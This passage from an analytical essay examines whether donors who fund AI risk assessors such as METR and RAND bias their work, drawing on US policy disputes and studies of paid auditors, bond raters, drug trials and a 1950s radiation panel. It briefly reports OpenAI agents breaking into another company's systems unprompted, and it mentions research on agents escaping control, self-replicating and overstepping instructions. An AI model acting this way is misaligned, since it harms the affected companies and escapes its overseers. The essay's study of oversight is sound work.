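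The shared figure of 10²⁶ is the most striking match, but it is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. Alstott's threshold was several times larger than any existing system had needed, and anyone who wanted a round number just above existing models might have picked the same one. The order also has two provisions that Alstott's testimony lacks. It sets a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and it covers tests for "self-replication or propagation", a danger that METR's researchers were already studying.

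Cruz's letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), makes a better point about Matheny, who was one of five trustees of a body that helps oversee Anthropic when Biden signed the order. The head of an organisation that advised on rules for AI developers therefore also had a role in governing one. Much of the rest of the letter is less careful. It calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, which it was not, and presents the order as a plan to control speech. Cruz also asked RAND to explain its role in detail. Comparing RAND's drafts with the White House's own would give far better evidence of that role than a comparison with public testimony.

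President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, certain tasks in Trump's own order of June 2026 resemble tasks in Biden's. Trump's officials had no wish to please Open Philanthropy, so security officials probably want some of this work regardless of who funds RAND. The 10²⁶ threshold also survives in the Illinois act, whose drafters could have taken it from Biden's order without reading Alstott.

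### The House letter on AI safety grants

Biden's administration had also given the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the job of setting up an AI Safety Institute. NIST was short of money and needed outside help. On 2 November 2023, its staff told the House Science Committee that the agency planned to award research grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition. A committee spokesperson told Politico that the plans did not come up at a public session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December (*Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*).

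Six members of the House Science Committee complained to NIST in a letter on 14 December 2023. The signatories were the Republican chair, Frank Lucas, the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and four subcommittee leaders, two from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). They wrote that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims". A footnote gave a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research that had not gone through academic peer review.

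The letter did not name the two groups. Two anonymous sources, one a policy professional at a large technology company, told Politico that RAND was one of the groups. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had not made a decision. It is unclear whether RAND ever received a grant.

There was no policy text to compare in this case. The money would have come from taxpayers, so a donor's influence would have been indirect. Open Philanthropy's gifts had helped RAND build expertise in AI, so RAND was ready when an understaffed agency needed someone quickly. A grant without competition would have given RAND an official role on the strength of that head start, and NIST would not have learned who else could do the work. In the 20-team example, open competition is one of the few ways for an official to hear from the fifteen teams the donor did not fund.

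Rumman Chowdhury welcomed the letter and complained of "AI governance hype", in which political views pass for science and determine what governments measure. Chowdhury co-founded a nonprofit that works on evaluating AI and might have wanted such grants, but the signatories had no such interest. Not all of them opposed outside assessors. One signatory, Jay Obernolte, later co-wrote the 2026 draft bill under which CAISI, the institute's successor, would choose private assessors.

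### SB 1047

A donor-funded group was most openly involved in California's SB 1047. The bill's official sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk, and two advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The bill would have required developers to test whether models costing more than $100 million to train could cause critical harm, and to take precautions against it. It would also have protected whistleblowers and created a state board to oversee such models.

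Sponsors support a bill's text by definition, so there is no need to compare texts here. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, also supported the bill, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener). OpenAI warned that the bill could drive businesses out of California, and Nancy Pelosi urged Governor Newsom not to sign it, according to Fortune (2024).

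Some opponents thought the sponsors had picked the wrong risks. Democrats on the House Science Committee called the bill "skewed towards addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" and said it largely ignored demonstrable risks. From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, reproduced this criticism along with a claim that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 80 percent. That is at one extreme of expert opinion, but legislators did not rely on Hendrycks alone, because the bill's opponents were numerous and had better connections.

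Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He objected that the bill covered models according to their size and cost, even though a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry" for the veto.

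Olle's inference has the same weakness as the case against the donors. The industry had money and got the veto it wanted, but that doesn't show that its money caused the veto. Newsom may have vetoed the bill for the reasons he gave in writing, and a year later he signed SB 53, the state's law on safety frameworks.

SB 1047 is also a small test of Raji's theory that strict rules serve incumbents. If OpenAI had expected the bill to protect it from smaller rivals, it should have supported the bill or at least kept quiet, but it opposed the bill. Other developers may have judged the bill differently, and a licensing system might help incumbents more than this bill would have.

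### From access to cause

Donors had little immediate success in these disputes. Congress did not create licences, Trump revoked the executive order, NIST backed away from awarding grants without competition, and Newsom vetoed the bill. Donors did better in the longer run, because later laws in California and Illinois require much of what donor-funded groups had been proposing. How powerful the donors appear therefore depends on whether one looks at the results up to January 2025 or at the laws of 2026.

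Neither impression shows what caused the laws. Suppose six of the 15 congressional offices that host a fellow introduce an AI bill (40 percent), compared with 50 of the other 520 offices (about 10 percent). That gap could overstate the fellows' effect, because an office that already plans to write an AI bill has more reason to ask for a fellow who understands AI. A fairer comparison would be with offices that asked for a fellow and did not get one. Horizon presumably knows which offices those were, so someone could try this.

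Reporters also choose cases that look like influence. They don't give front-page coverage to a fellow who spent a year on rural broadband or a RAND recommendation that officials ignored. Four disputes selected this way therefore can't show how often donor-funded advice succeeds. They can disprove particular claims, such as Cruz's about the six recommendations, and show who took part in the discussions. Drafts and e-mails could also show that an official changed a provision after a funded adviser objected to it, but not whether an adviser with a different funder would have objected too.

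The critics also disagree about what the donors want. Raji and many of Politico's sources wanted stronger rules against existing harms and thought the donors were distracting Congress from those harms, while Cruz wanted fewer rules and thought the donors were promoting too many. Both accused the donors of helping large AI companies. Donors might do all of this at once by supporting rules that are expensive for start-ups and irrelevant to biased software, but evidence for one charge doesn't support the others.

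The complaint that the risks were speculative has held up worst. In 2023 many AI thinkers told Politico that the long-term threats worrying Open Philanthropy were science fiction. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to. People who had studied uncontrolled agents for years turned out to be useful, which supports the donors' claim that they filled a gap in expertise before governments saw the need. The incident doesn't show that AI will destroy humanity, or that Congress was right to neglect biased software.

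### The 2026 campaign against METR

By then the political argument had moved from Open Philanthropy to the assessors themselves. In September 2026, after several leaders of AI companies called for slower development, Trump and his officials attacked both the warnings and the movement they associated with them. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said a "Doomer Industrial Complex" wanted rules that would handicap America. Trump said of the idea that AI might take over, "The whole thing is a hoax." Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, collects these remarks and explains the administration's main argument, that this view of safety would let China get ahead.

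The strength of that policy argument does not depend on whether a foundation has ever funded an assessor. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the attacks on effective altruism as a way to discredit wider worries about AI before they lead to legislation. If so, the attacks had not worked, since a Politico poll found that 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

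METR became a target of criticism because it had investigated the Hugging Face break-in and because Anthropic favoured it as an evaluator. The most specific complaint was that one of the lead outside investigators of the break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

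Christiano was not yet on OpenAI's board during the investigation, so the charge that a board member's spouse was investigating the company is wrong. However, the timing does not rule out that OpenAI and Christiano were already discussing the appointment. AEF-1's recusal rule would not settle the matter, because it covers shares and not board seats. METR could address the remaining doubt by publishing when the investigator learned of the offer.

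On 14 September, Kevin Bass, a critic of Anthropic, made a much broader accusation and called for a congressional investigation. Bass (2026) claimed that Good Ventures held more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock, that it was the "overwhelming funder" of the groups around Anthropic, and that METR was therefore "on Anthropic's payroll". The payroll claim is false in any ordinary sense, because METR takes no payment from Anthropic. The claim that METR depends on Good Ventures also goes well beyond the indirect links in the public records.

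Bass also argued that the funding reinforces itself. As Anthropic's shares rise, he wrote, the same pool of money pays for more evaluators and more alarming journalism, and the alarm makes Anthropic's models look more powerful. This is plausible, but Bass treats alarm as good for Anthropic, and reassurance would also be good for it, so almost any finding METR published would fit his theory. His argument would be more convincing if he had identified a result that an independent METR would have published and shown that METR avoided it.

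A week later, the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). The paper compares AI safety to the field that fought disinformation on social media. It argues that supposedly neutral experts in that field used government ties and media pressure to gain power over what people could say. Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 suggested ways for Facebook to restrict Donald Trump's posts and in 2023 began advising an OpenAI programme on public participation in AI rules.

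The group's worry about free speech is reasonable, because whoever decides what counts as a "safe" model could influence what chatbots tell hundreds of millions of people. But METR studies whether agents escape control, not which political opinions a chatbot expresses, and Ovadya's career is weak evidence about METR. The group objects to METR itself because its chief executive has supported open borders and because it works with RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government. The chief executive's view on immigration has no obvious bearing on METR's measurements of what AI agents can do, and RAND's federal income, if anything, makes private donors less important to RAND.

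The group has a stronger argument when it objects that the people who define the danger may also be chosen to judge how it is managed. METR helped invent the developers' safety policies and now reviews how Anthropic manages risk. It would be fair to ask that someone else do one of those jobs.

METR's main reply to these criticisms is that it refuses developers' money and that expertise is scarce. Barnes argued earlier that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models, so METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for those companies.

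*Clarifying METR's auditing role* denied that METR claimed to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". This was honest when METR mostly ran experiments, but it is harder to maintain now that six of its staff work inside Anthropic and politicians cite its findings.

White House officials had no settled alternative in September. One told Curi that the companies knew the subject best and should agree among themselves on what they wanted, because "These people are not 12-year-olds". Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. By the end of the month, the administration had signed the accord requiring companies to hire outside auditors, which does not exclude METR. In October a government task force chose Emil Michael, the defence official who had called the ideology of effective altruism "dangerous", to set up incident reporting.

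### Money on the other side

Technology companies, like AI safety donors, spend money to influence AI policy. Open Philanthropy spent $2.87 million on the 2022 class of Horizon fellows. That year Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying, according to Lazzaro, or about 24 times as much. The comparison is rough, because those companies also lobby on tax, competition and many other issues, and because a fellow who works in a senator's office for a year may influence policy more than many meetings with paid lobbyists. Spending on the fellowship has also grown, with Good Ventures giving Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

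Since 2025 both sides have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the committee had spent only $28.4 million by 16 October 2026, although it had looked likely to overwhelm its opponents. It had received no donations in the previous quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after protests from OpenAI's staff. The committee and its affiliates still had more than $20 million.

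Money and policy can be only loosely connected, as Leading the Future's largest known fight shows. The group spent $8.2 million, more than a quarter of its total, against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, then endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Committees that favour regulation were raising money at the same time. Guardrails Alliance announced $1.65 million in new donations, and Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. These sums are far smaller than Leading the Future's original fund. However, Hashim and Irwin, whose publication is sympathetic to AI safety, think the safety side is now willing to outspend Leading the Future.

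Saunders-Hastings's exception for elite giving that offsets other undemocratic influence seems to apply here, since the companies' spending would otherwise face little organised opposition. But some of the money for regulation also comes from the industry. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have given to the safety side, and Anthropic backs the group Public First. In October, Public First gave another $3 million to a committee supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. If Wiener wins and writes a federal law on outside assessment, Anthropic, which the law would cover, will have helped to elect him.

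## Experiments and statistical studies of payer influence in other fields

Each of those political disputes happened once, so nobody can compare it with the same dispute under a different funder. Researchers in other fields, however, have compared thousands of drug trials by who paid for them, and in India they randomly chose which pollution auditors the polluters would pay. The findings apply to AI only in part, because most of the payers in these studies stood to profit from a particular result, and many AI safety donors say they do not.

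### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the plant's air emissions and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. On paper the rules are strict. The regulator recertifies auditors every two years and can decertify those who cheat, and an audit firm may serve the same plant for at most three years in a row.

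In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system on all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old arrangement for the two years of the experiment. For the other half, the researchers made four changes. They assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers paid the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

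Under the old system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was less than it would have cost to take all the samples, so some auditors presumably skipped samples and invented the readings. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while rechecks found that 59 percent did. Suspiciously, almost three quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where they would satisfy the regulator without looking too good to be true.

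The table covers all pollutants and follows from the study's regression estimates.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit on recheck | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80 percent of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations when the plant was not paying it, so better auditors joining the new scheme cannot explain the drop.

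About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme 1 percent of readings are capped. The reductions were mostly in water pollution and at the worst plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This makes sense because the regulator rarely closed or disconnected a plant for a small violation, but usually did so, or threatened to, when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

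The experiment cannot show which of the four changes worked, because they were introduced together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each one separately. Reported pollution jumped in the reformed group at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, since an unsupervised auditor could simply keep the money. The experiment also had a cooperative regulator, which approved the changes and had people on the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. If the experiment had run longer, the people doing the rechecks might have started colluding with the auditors.

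The results are most worrying for audits that AI developers pay for, such as those Illinois will allow. These auditors would have the same reason to build a reputation for leniency as Gujarat's auditors, who were also paid by the companies they audited.

An assessor funded by donations is better placed than one paid by the company it assesses. The Gujarat experiment paid auditors from a central pool of money raised for the study, and a plant could not withdraw that money after a bad report. But the plants also could not choose their auditors, whereas Anthropic chose METR and can end METR's access.

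Rechecks are harder to copy in AI risk assessment. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later or rerun a coding benchmark on the same model, but it cannot recheck a judgement about catastrophic risk in that way. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic varied so much with the analysis that if a second team got a different number, nobody would know which team was right and should receive the bonus.

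### Bond ratings after 1974

A bond rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1970 Moody's, one of the two big American rating agencies, stopped relying on fees from investors and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. The other, Standard and Poor's (S&P), did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

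Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and rose afterwards until the two no longer differed. A general improvement in companies' finances would not explain this, since it would have raised both agencies' ratings.

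The ratings increase was modest. In an earlier summary covering bonds issued from 1971 to 1978, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average at about 20 percent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only where its conflict of interest was greater, for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

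*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), however, found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers, and interpreted the increase in ratings that Jiang and colleagues had found as a sign of more informative ratings. Issuers that pay for a rating may also be more willing to share private information. The effects of better information and conflicts of interest are hard to separate, because the bonds with the greatest conflict of interest included those of lower credit quality, for which private information might matter most.

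Later evidence fits the conflict-of-interest account better. Research summarised in the Review of Finance found that agencies were most optimistic about whichever type of investment was earning them the most. In 2005 complex securities built from pools of loans brought in 2.5 times as much rating revenue as corporate bonds, but by 2009 corporate bonds were bringing in more. It is hard to see why the agencies' private information would have followed their revenue so closely.

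A similar dispute could easily arise over AI. Suppose an assessor with employee-like access gives a developer a more favorable report than an outsider does. The assessor may be biased, or it may have seen safeguards that the outsider could not. Bond researchers can check ratings against later defaults, but AI researchers could do the equivalent only for common failures, such as agents overstepping their instructions.

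The method would work well for AI risk assessors. SecureBio asks some developers, but not others, to cover the cost of its assessments. If a second assessor with stable funding tested the same models, researchers could compare the two assessors' results to see whether SecureBio was more lenient towards developers that paid than towards those that didn't.

### Drug and device trials

Medicine has far more data on payer influence. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed research on drugs and medical devices for Cochrane, an organisation known for systematic reviews of medical evidence. They found 75 papers that compared manufacturer-funded studies with studies funded by others. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, which adds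 that earlier reviews reached similar results.

According to the abstract of *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, manufacturer-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to have favourable results on whether a treatment works. If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies favoured the product, about 64 out of 100 manufacturer-funded studies would be expected to do so. The conclusions also matched the results less often in manufacturer-funded studies (risk ratio 0.83, 95 percent confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98), but this finding rests on only six papers.

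Lundh and colleagues found that the usual checks on a study's quality could not explain the difference. A company can run a trial flawlessly but choose a bad question, for instance by comparing its drug with too low a dose of a rival's. Medical Xpress (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can affect a study, including selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. In that article, Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, complains that no standard tool for judging such studies counts industry sponsorship as a risk of bias.

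The review's conclusion that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results is stronger than its evidence allows, because nobody assigned the funding at random. A company may drop a weak drug early and pay for large trials only of promising ones, and those trials would succeed more often even if everyone was scrupulous. It is also unclear how much sponsorship exaggerates a drug's benefits. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that 19 papers had data on the size of the effects, but reported it too differently for the reviewers to combine.

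*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, a newer study, found the same tendency among 409 trials with some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. The study reports this as an odds ratio of 2.9, which makes the difference seem larger than the percentages do.

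The pattern seen in medicine also appears in nutrition research. In *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, Katan (2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded entirely by industry reported an unfavourable result, while seven of the other 19 did.

In AI, the closest equivalent to a manufacturer's trial is a developer's evaluation of its own model, and most evaluations cited in system cards are of this kind. The Cochrane review is a good reason to read them with suspicion. It is much weaker evidence about donors, who have no product to sell. A similar comparison of donor-funded assessments with others might find them more alarming, less alarming or no different.

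The failure of the quality checks does apply to AI risk assessors. An assessor could answer every question on AEF-1's checklist well and still have studied whatever most interested its donor.

Researchers could easily repeat the comparison of results with conclusions for AI. They could remove the conclusions from published assessments, ask readers who do not know the funder to write their own, and check whether donor-funded assessors drew more alarming conclusions from the same results than these readers did. This would detect spin, but not bias in the choice of tests.

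### Company gifts and comments on regulations

Corporate foundations resemble AI safety donors more closely than drug companies do, because they give money to nonprofits that then advise the government. American federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, let anyone comment on it, and discuss the comments when they issue the final version. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) combines this written record for 2003 to 2016 with the tax returns of large companies' foundations. The data include 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received grants from corporate foundations and commented on at least one rule.

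The study first tested whether companies and their grantees commented on the same rules. Any particular company and nonprofit had a 0.175 percent chance of doing so in a given year. The chance was 76 percent higher if the company's foundation had given the nonprofit money that year or the year before, after allowing for how often that pair normally commented together. Stricter controls reduced the figure to 46 percent. Under those controls, gifts in the year after the comments made no difference, which is hard to explain if the company and the nonprofit simply shared an interest in the subject.

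Next they used software to compare the wording of the comments. After a gift, a company's and a nonprofit's comments were more alike than usual for that pair, by about 6 percent of a standard deviation. The effect is small, and the evidence for it is weak because it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. They also measured how negative each comment sounded, in case donors and grantees were using the same words to argue opposite sides. Gifts had no clear effect on this measure, so it is unlikely that the money was going to the companies' opponents, but there is also no sign that grantees moved closer to their donors in tone.

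The final tests examined whether agencies paid more attention to a company's comment when a recent grantee of the company had commented on the same rule. In those cases, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment by about 16 percent of a standard deviation, and agencies that often name commenters named the company 33 percent more often. The results did not change after controlling for the company's spending on lobbyists. These tests show that companies got more attention, but not whether the rule itself changed as a result, because they covered only the agency's explanation of the rule.

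Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Nonprofits may sell their comments, or companies may give money to nonprofits that already agree with them so that those nonprofits can afford to comment. The second explanation, a selection effect, can still mislead officials, who see a company and a nonprofit agree and do not know that the company funded the nonprofit.

Funders sometimes influence what recipients say and sometimes choose recipients whose views already suit them. The Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from a power company and filed comments copied from the company's lobbying material. Its director later said that it had to support the utilities if it wanted the money. The oil company Mobil's foundation gave reasons for its grants in its 1994 budget, which recommended $15,000 for a marine research station in Bermuda and noted that one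 scientist's findings were "generally quite supportive of oil industry activities". Nothing in that entry suggests that Mobil asked the scientist to change the findings.

Most corporate giving probably has no political motive. A companion study, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), estimated that 6.3 percent of it may be politically motivated. *Hall of Mirrors* also offers evidence, marginal at best, that gifts have less effect on whether research organisations comment. If this is true, it would be reassuring about AI risk assessors.

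Officials can more easily find out who funds an AI risk assessor than who funds a charity writing to them about mortgages, unless the assessor's money comes through a pooled fund. They could still be misled if they hear from several organisations without realising that those organisations share a donor.

### When the payer owns shares

*Hall of Mirrors* is the closest of the four studies to the case of a foundation that funds assessors and holds shares in a developer. It follows charitable money through nonprofits to government, from donors with a financial interest in the outcome. But those donors are corporate foundations, which belong to the companies that want the favourable rule, whereas Good Ventures does not belong to Anthropic or Google.

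Another study of rating agencies is a closer match on ownership. From 2001 to 2010, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5 percent of Moody's, as well as shares in companies whose bonds Moody's rated. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's rated the bonds of the two investors' important holdings more favourably than S&P did. The difference was larger when the investors held more shares or had held them for longer. According to Kedia and colleagues, neither the characteristics of the companies nor better information at Moody's explains the difference.

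A donor who owns shares in Anthropic and funds an assessor of Anthropic is in a similar position, with interests on both sides of the assessment. The donor cannot vote at the assessor's annual meeting but can decline to renew a grant, which may worry a small nonprofit more than a shareholder's vote would worry Moody's. Berkshire Hathaway invests to make money, while donors who have given up personal profit from their Anthropic shares, as Moskovitz and Tuna reportedly have, might well think a harsh report was worth a fall in the shares' value.

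*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards the position of the investor paying for them, although scrutiny from a company's more sophisticated investors reduced the bias. The findings are preliminary, but they suggest that switching from the assessed company to another payer replaces the company's preferences with the new payer's.

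Those investors still had money at stake, and none of these studies tested a payer whose only stake was a belief. Such payers could still influence assessors. Gujarat's auditors shaded their reports because they wanted to be hired again, and that incentive depends on what the payer wants to hear, whatever the reason. A donor known to reward alarming findings could have the same effect as a factory owner known to reward clean ones. The effect of a donor known to reward accuracy would be closer to that of the bonus in the experiment's second year. The lack of a commercial motive is therefore less reassuring than donors might hope, and it is more useful to ask how they react to a report that contradicts them.

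### Data that would help for AI

Researchers could apply the Moody's method to AI if two assessors examined the same developers. Suppose a donor who owns shares in developer X funds assessor A but not assessor B, and both score how well developers control their agents. A gives X 75 points and developer Y 60, while B gives X 68 and Y 61. X leads Y by 15 points in A's scores and by 7 in B's, so A rates X 8 points higher relative to Y than B does. One such result could be chance, or A could know something about X that B does not. The difference would be more suspicious if it grew whenever the donor bought more shares in X and vanished when the donor sold them.

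Measuring how funding affects AI assessments requires the dates and sizes of donors' shareholdings, which assessors do not generally publish, and two assessors with similar access, which developers rarely give. It also requires many more assessments. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in false reports from 29 to 5 percent, as in Gujarat, researchers would need about 35 independent assessments under each funding arrangement. To detect an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, they would need almost 400 under each. METR lists 15 model evaluations in all. Having both assessors test the same models would reduce the number needed, but probably not enough to detect a subtle bias within the next few years.

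To study selection, researchers would also need to know which applicants donors rejected. Grantmakers have that information and could share it in confidence, along with each applicant's earlier writing on AI risk. A grantmaker with more good applicants than money could choose among them at random. Comparing what the funded and rejected applicants later published would show whether a grant changes a team's conclusions or only determines which teams can afford to publish them.

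## Earlier cases: radiation, workplace chemicals and global health

Assessors have published too few reports on AI for statistics of that kind. No AI standard is old enough to show how well it holds up over time, but some standards in other fields are. Private money or private committees did much to shape American limits on radiation and on chemicals in workplace air, as well as the figures that many governments use to compare diseases. Researchers have since read some of the minutes and letters behind these standards, and decades of later evidence help to show how good the advice was.

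### Rockefeller money and the radiation panel

In 1954, when Americans were reading conflicting reports about the effects of radiation, people at a Rockefeller Foundation board meeting asked Detlev Bronk whether there was a way to get definitive answers. Bronk sat on the board and was president of the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the US government. The Academy proposed six committees, and the foundation paid for them. Adams (2014), in *Motives for pushing a no-threshold dose radiation risk model*, takes this account from a biography of Warren Weaver, the foundation officer who chaired the genetics panel. *A message to Fukushima*, an article hostile to the panel's conclusions, puts the grants at $275,000.

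Weaver, a mathematician with no training in genetics, ran the foundation's natural sciences programme from 1932 to 1959, when it gave more than $90 million to experimental biology. At least four panel members had received Rockefeller grants before 1956, including Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations. Several kept receiving them afterwards.

Until then, officials had assumed that radiation did no harm below a certain threshold dose. In June 1956 the panel advised them to use a linear model of genetic damage instead:

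extra harm = k × dose

Here k is a constant, so half the dose does half the harm and only a dose of zero is safe. Suppose 100 units of radiation harm one person in 100. In the linear model, 1 unit harms one person in 10,000, so giving 1 unit to each of 100 million people harms 10,000 of them. If there is a threshold at 10 units, that dose harms nobody. The choice of model therefore greatly affected estimates of the harm from fallout, which gave a tiny dose to almost everyone.

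The panel had to choose a limit itself, because a linear model cannot determine how much harm is acceptable. It recommended that the population's reproductive cells receive an average of no more than 10 roentgens (a unit of X-ray exposure) from man-made radiation by age 30. It also recommended that no individual receive more than 50 by that age, or more than another 50 by age 40. These limits combined a scientific estimate with a judgement about how many mutations the public should accept in return for medical X-rays, reactors and bombs.

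The Atomic Energy Commission, which had favoured the threshold model, also tested nuclear bombs. *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I* (Calabrese and Giordano, 2022) describes how President Eisenhower moved the assessment of radiation risks to a new Federal Radiation Council. The council accepted the linear model almost immediately and drew its advisory committee largely from the genetics panel. Regulators later applied the model, now called the linear no-threshold model (LNT), to cancer and to chemicals that cause it.

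### Calabrese's charge

Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts, has spent more than 15 years arguing that this advice was corrupt. He supports hormesis, the idea that small doses of a harmful agent can be beneficial. In *LNTgate* (2016), he accuses the panel of deliberately misrepresenting the research record to serve an ideology. At a meeting in February 1956, none of the 17 members objected when one of them read out what Calabrese calls a "Geneticists' Creed", which said that radiation damage to genes was linear, cumulative and irreversible.

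The evidence about money comes mainly from the transcript of another session that month. Weaver told the panel he would fight inside the foundation for "a very substantial amount of free support for genetics" if the geneticists ended up with "a real case for it". He introduced this as "the dangerous remark".

Two panel members also wrote incriminating letters, which Adams quotes from Calabrese's work. Milislav Demerec admitted he had a hard time "keeping a straight face" when people talked about the tremendous dangers of irradiation. Theodosius Dobzhansky replied that for the sake of genetics research "we are willing to stretch a point when necessary", but warned against stretching it to breaking point.

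It is well documented that Weaver, the chairman, held out the prospect of money to the panel and that at least two members saw public fear as good for their field. The claim that this changed the panel's advice is an inference. Weaver did not say which conclusion would earn the money, although the members could infer that a frightening report would make a better case for it than a reassuring one. The letters date from 1957, after the report, and are about exaggerating the size of the danger, which someone can do while sincerely believing that harm is proportional to dose.

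Adams, a nuclear advocate, goes further and suggests that the Rockefellers wanted people to fear radiation because their fortune came from oil. Nuclear power did threaten oil and gas, but Adams cites no letter or minutes in which anyone at the foundation links radiation fears to oil interests. His suggestion is an inference from the source of the money, much like the claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll.

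Calabrese and Giordano also found that four panel members complained in private letters in February 1960 that the panel had never seen the popular version of the report before the Academy published it. Staff at *Scientific American* had written this version, and Weaver had approved it in a hurry. Muller was especially annoyed by its statement that human mutations with observable effects "are believed to be universally harmful", which he considered an unpardonable overstatement.

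That fits poorly with the theory that the geneticists exaggerated for money, because the most famous of them was objecting to an exaggeration. But he and the others had let the public believe it for almost four years. Calabrese and Giordano suggest that the geneticists may not have wanted to embarrass Weaver and the foundation, though they admit that this is speculative.

### The replies

In *Lessons to be learned from a contentious challenge to mainstream radiobiological science*, the physicist Jan Beyea reviews the studies available in 1956 and concludes that they overwhelmingly favoured a linear model for genetic damage. The outlying studies more often suggested that small doses did more harm than a linear model predicts. Beyea also concludes that the panel suppressed no calculations and that Calabrese's claims of bias rest on misread texts.

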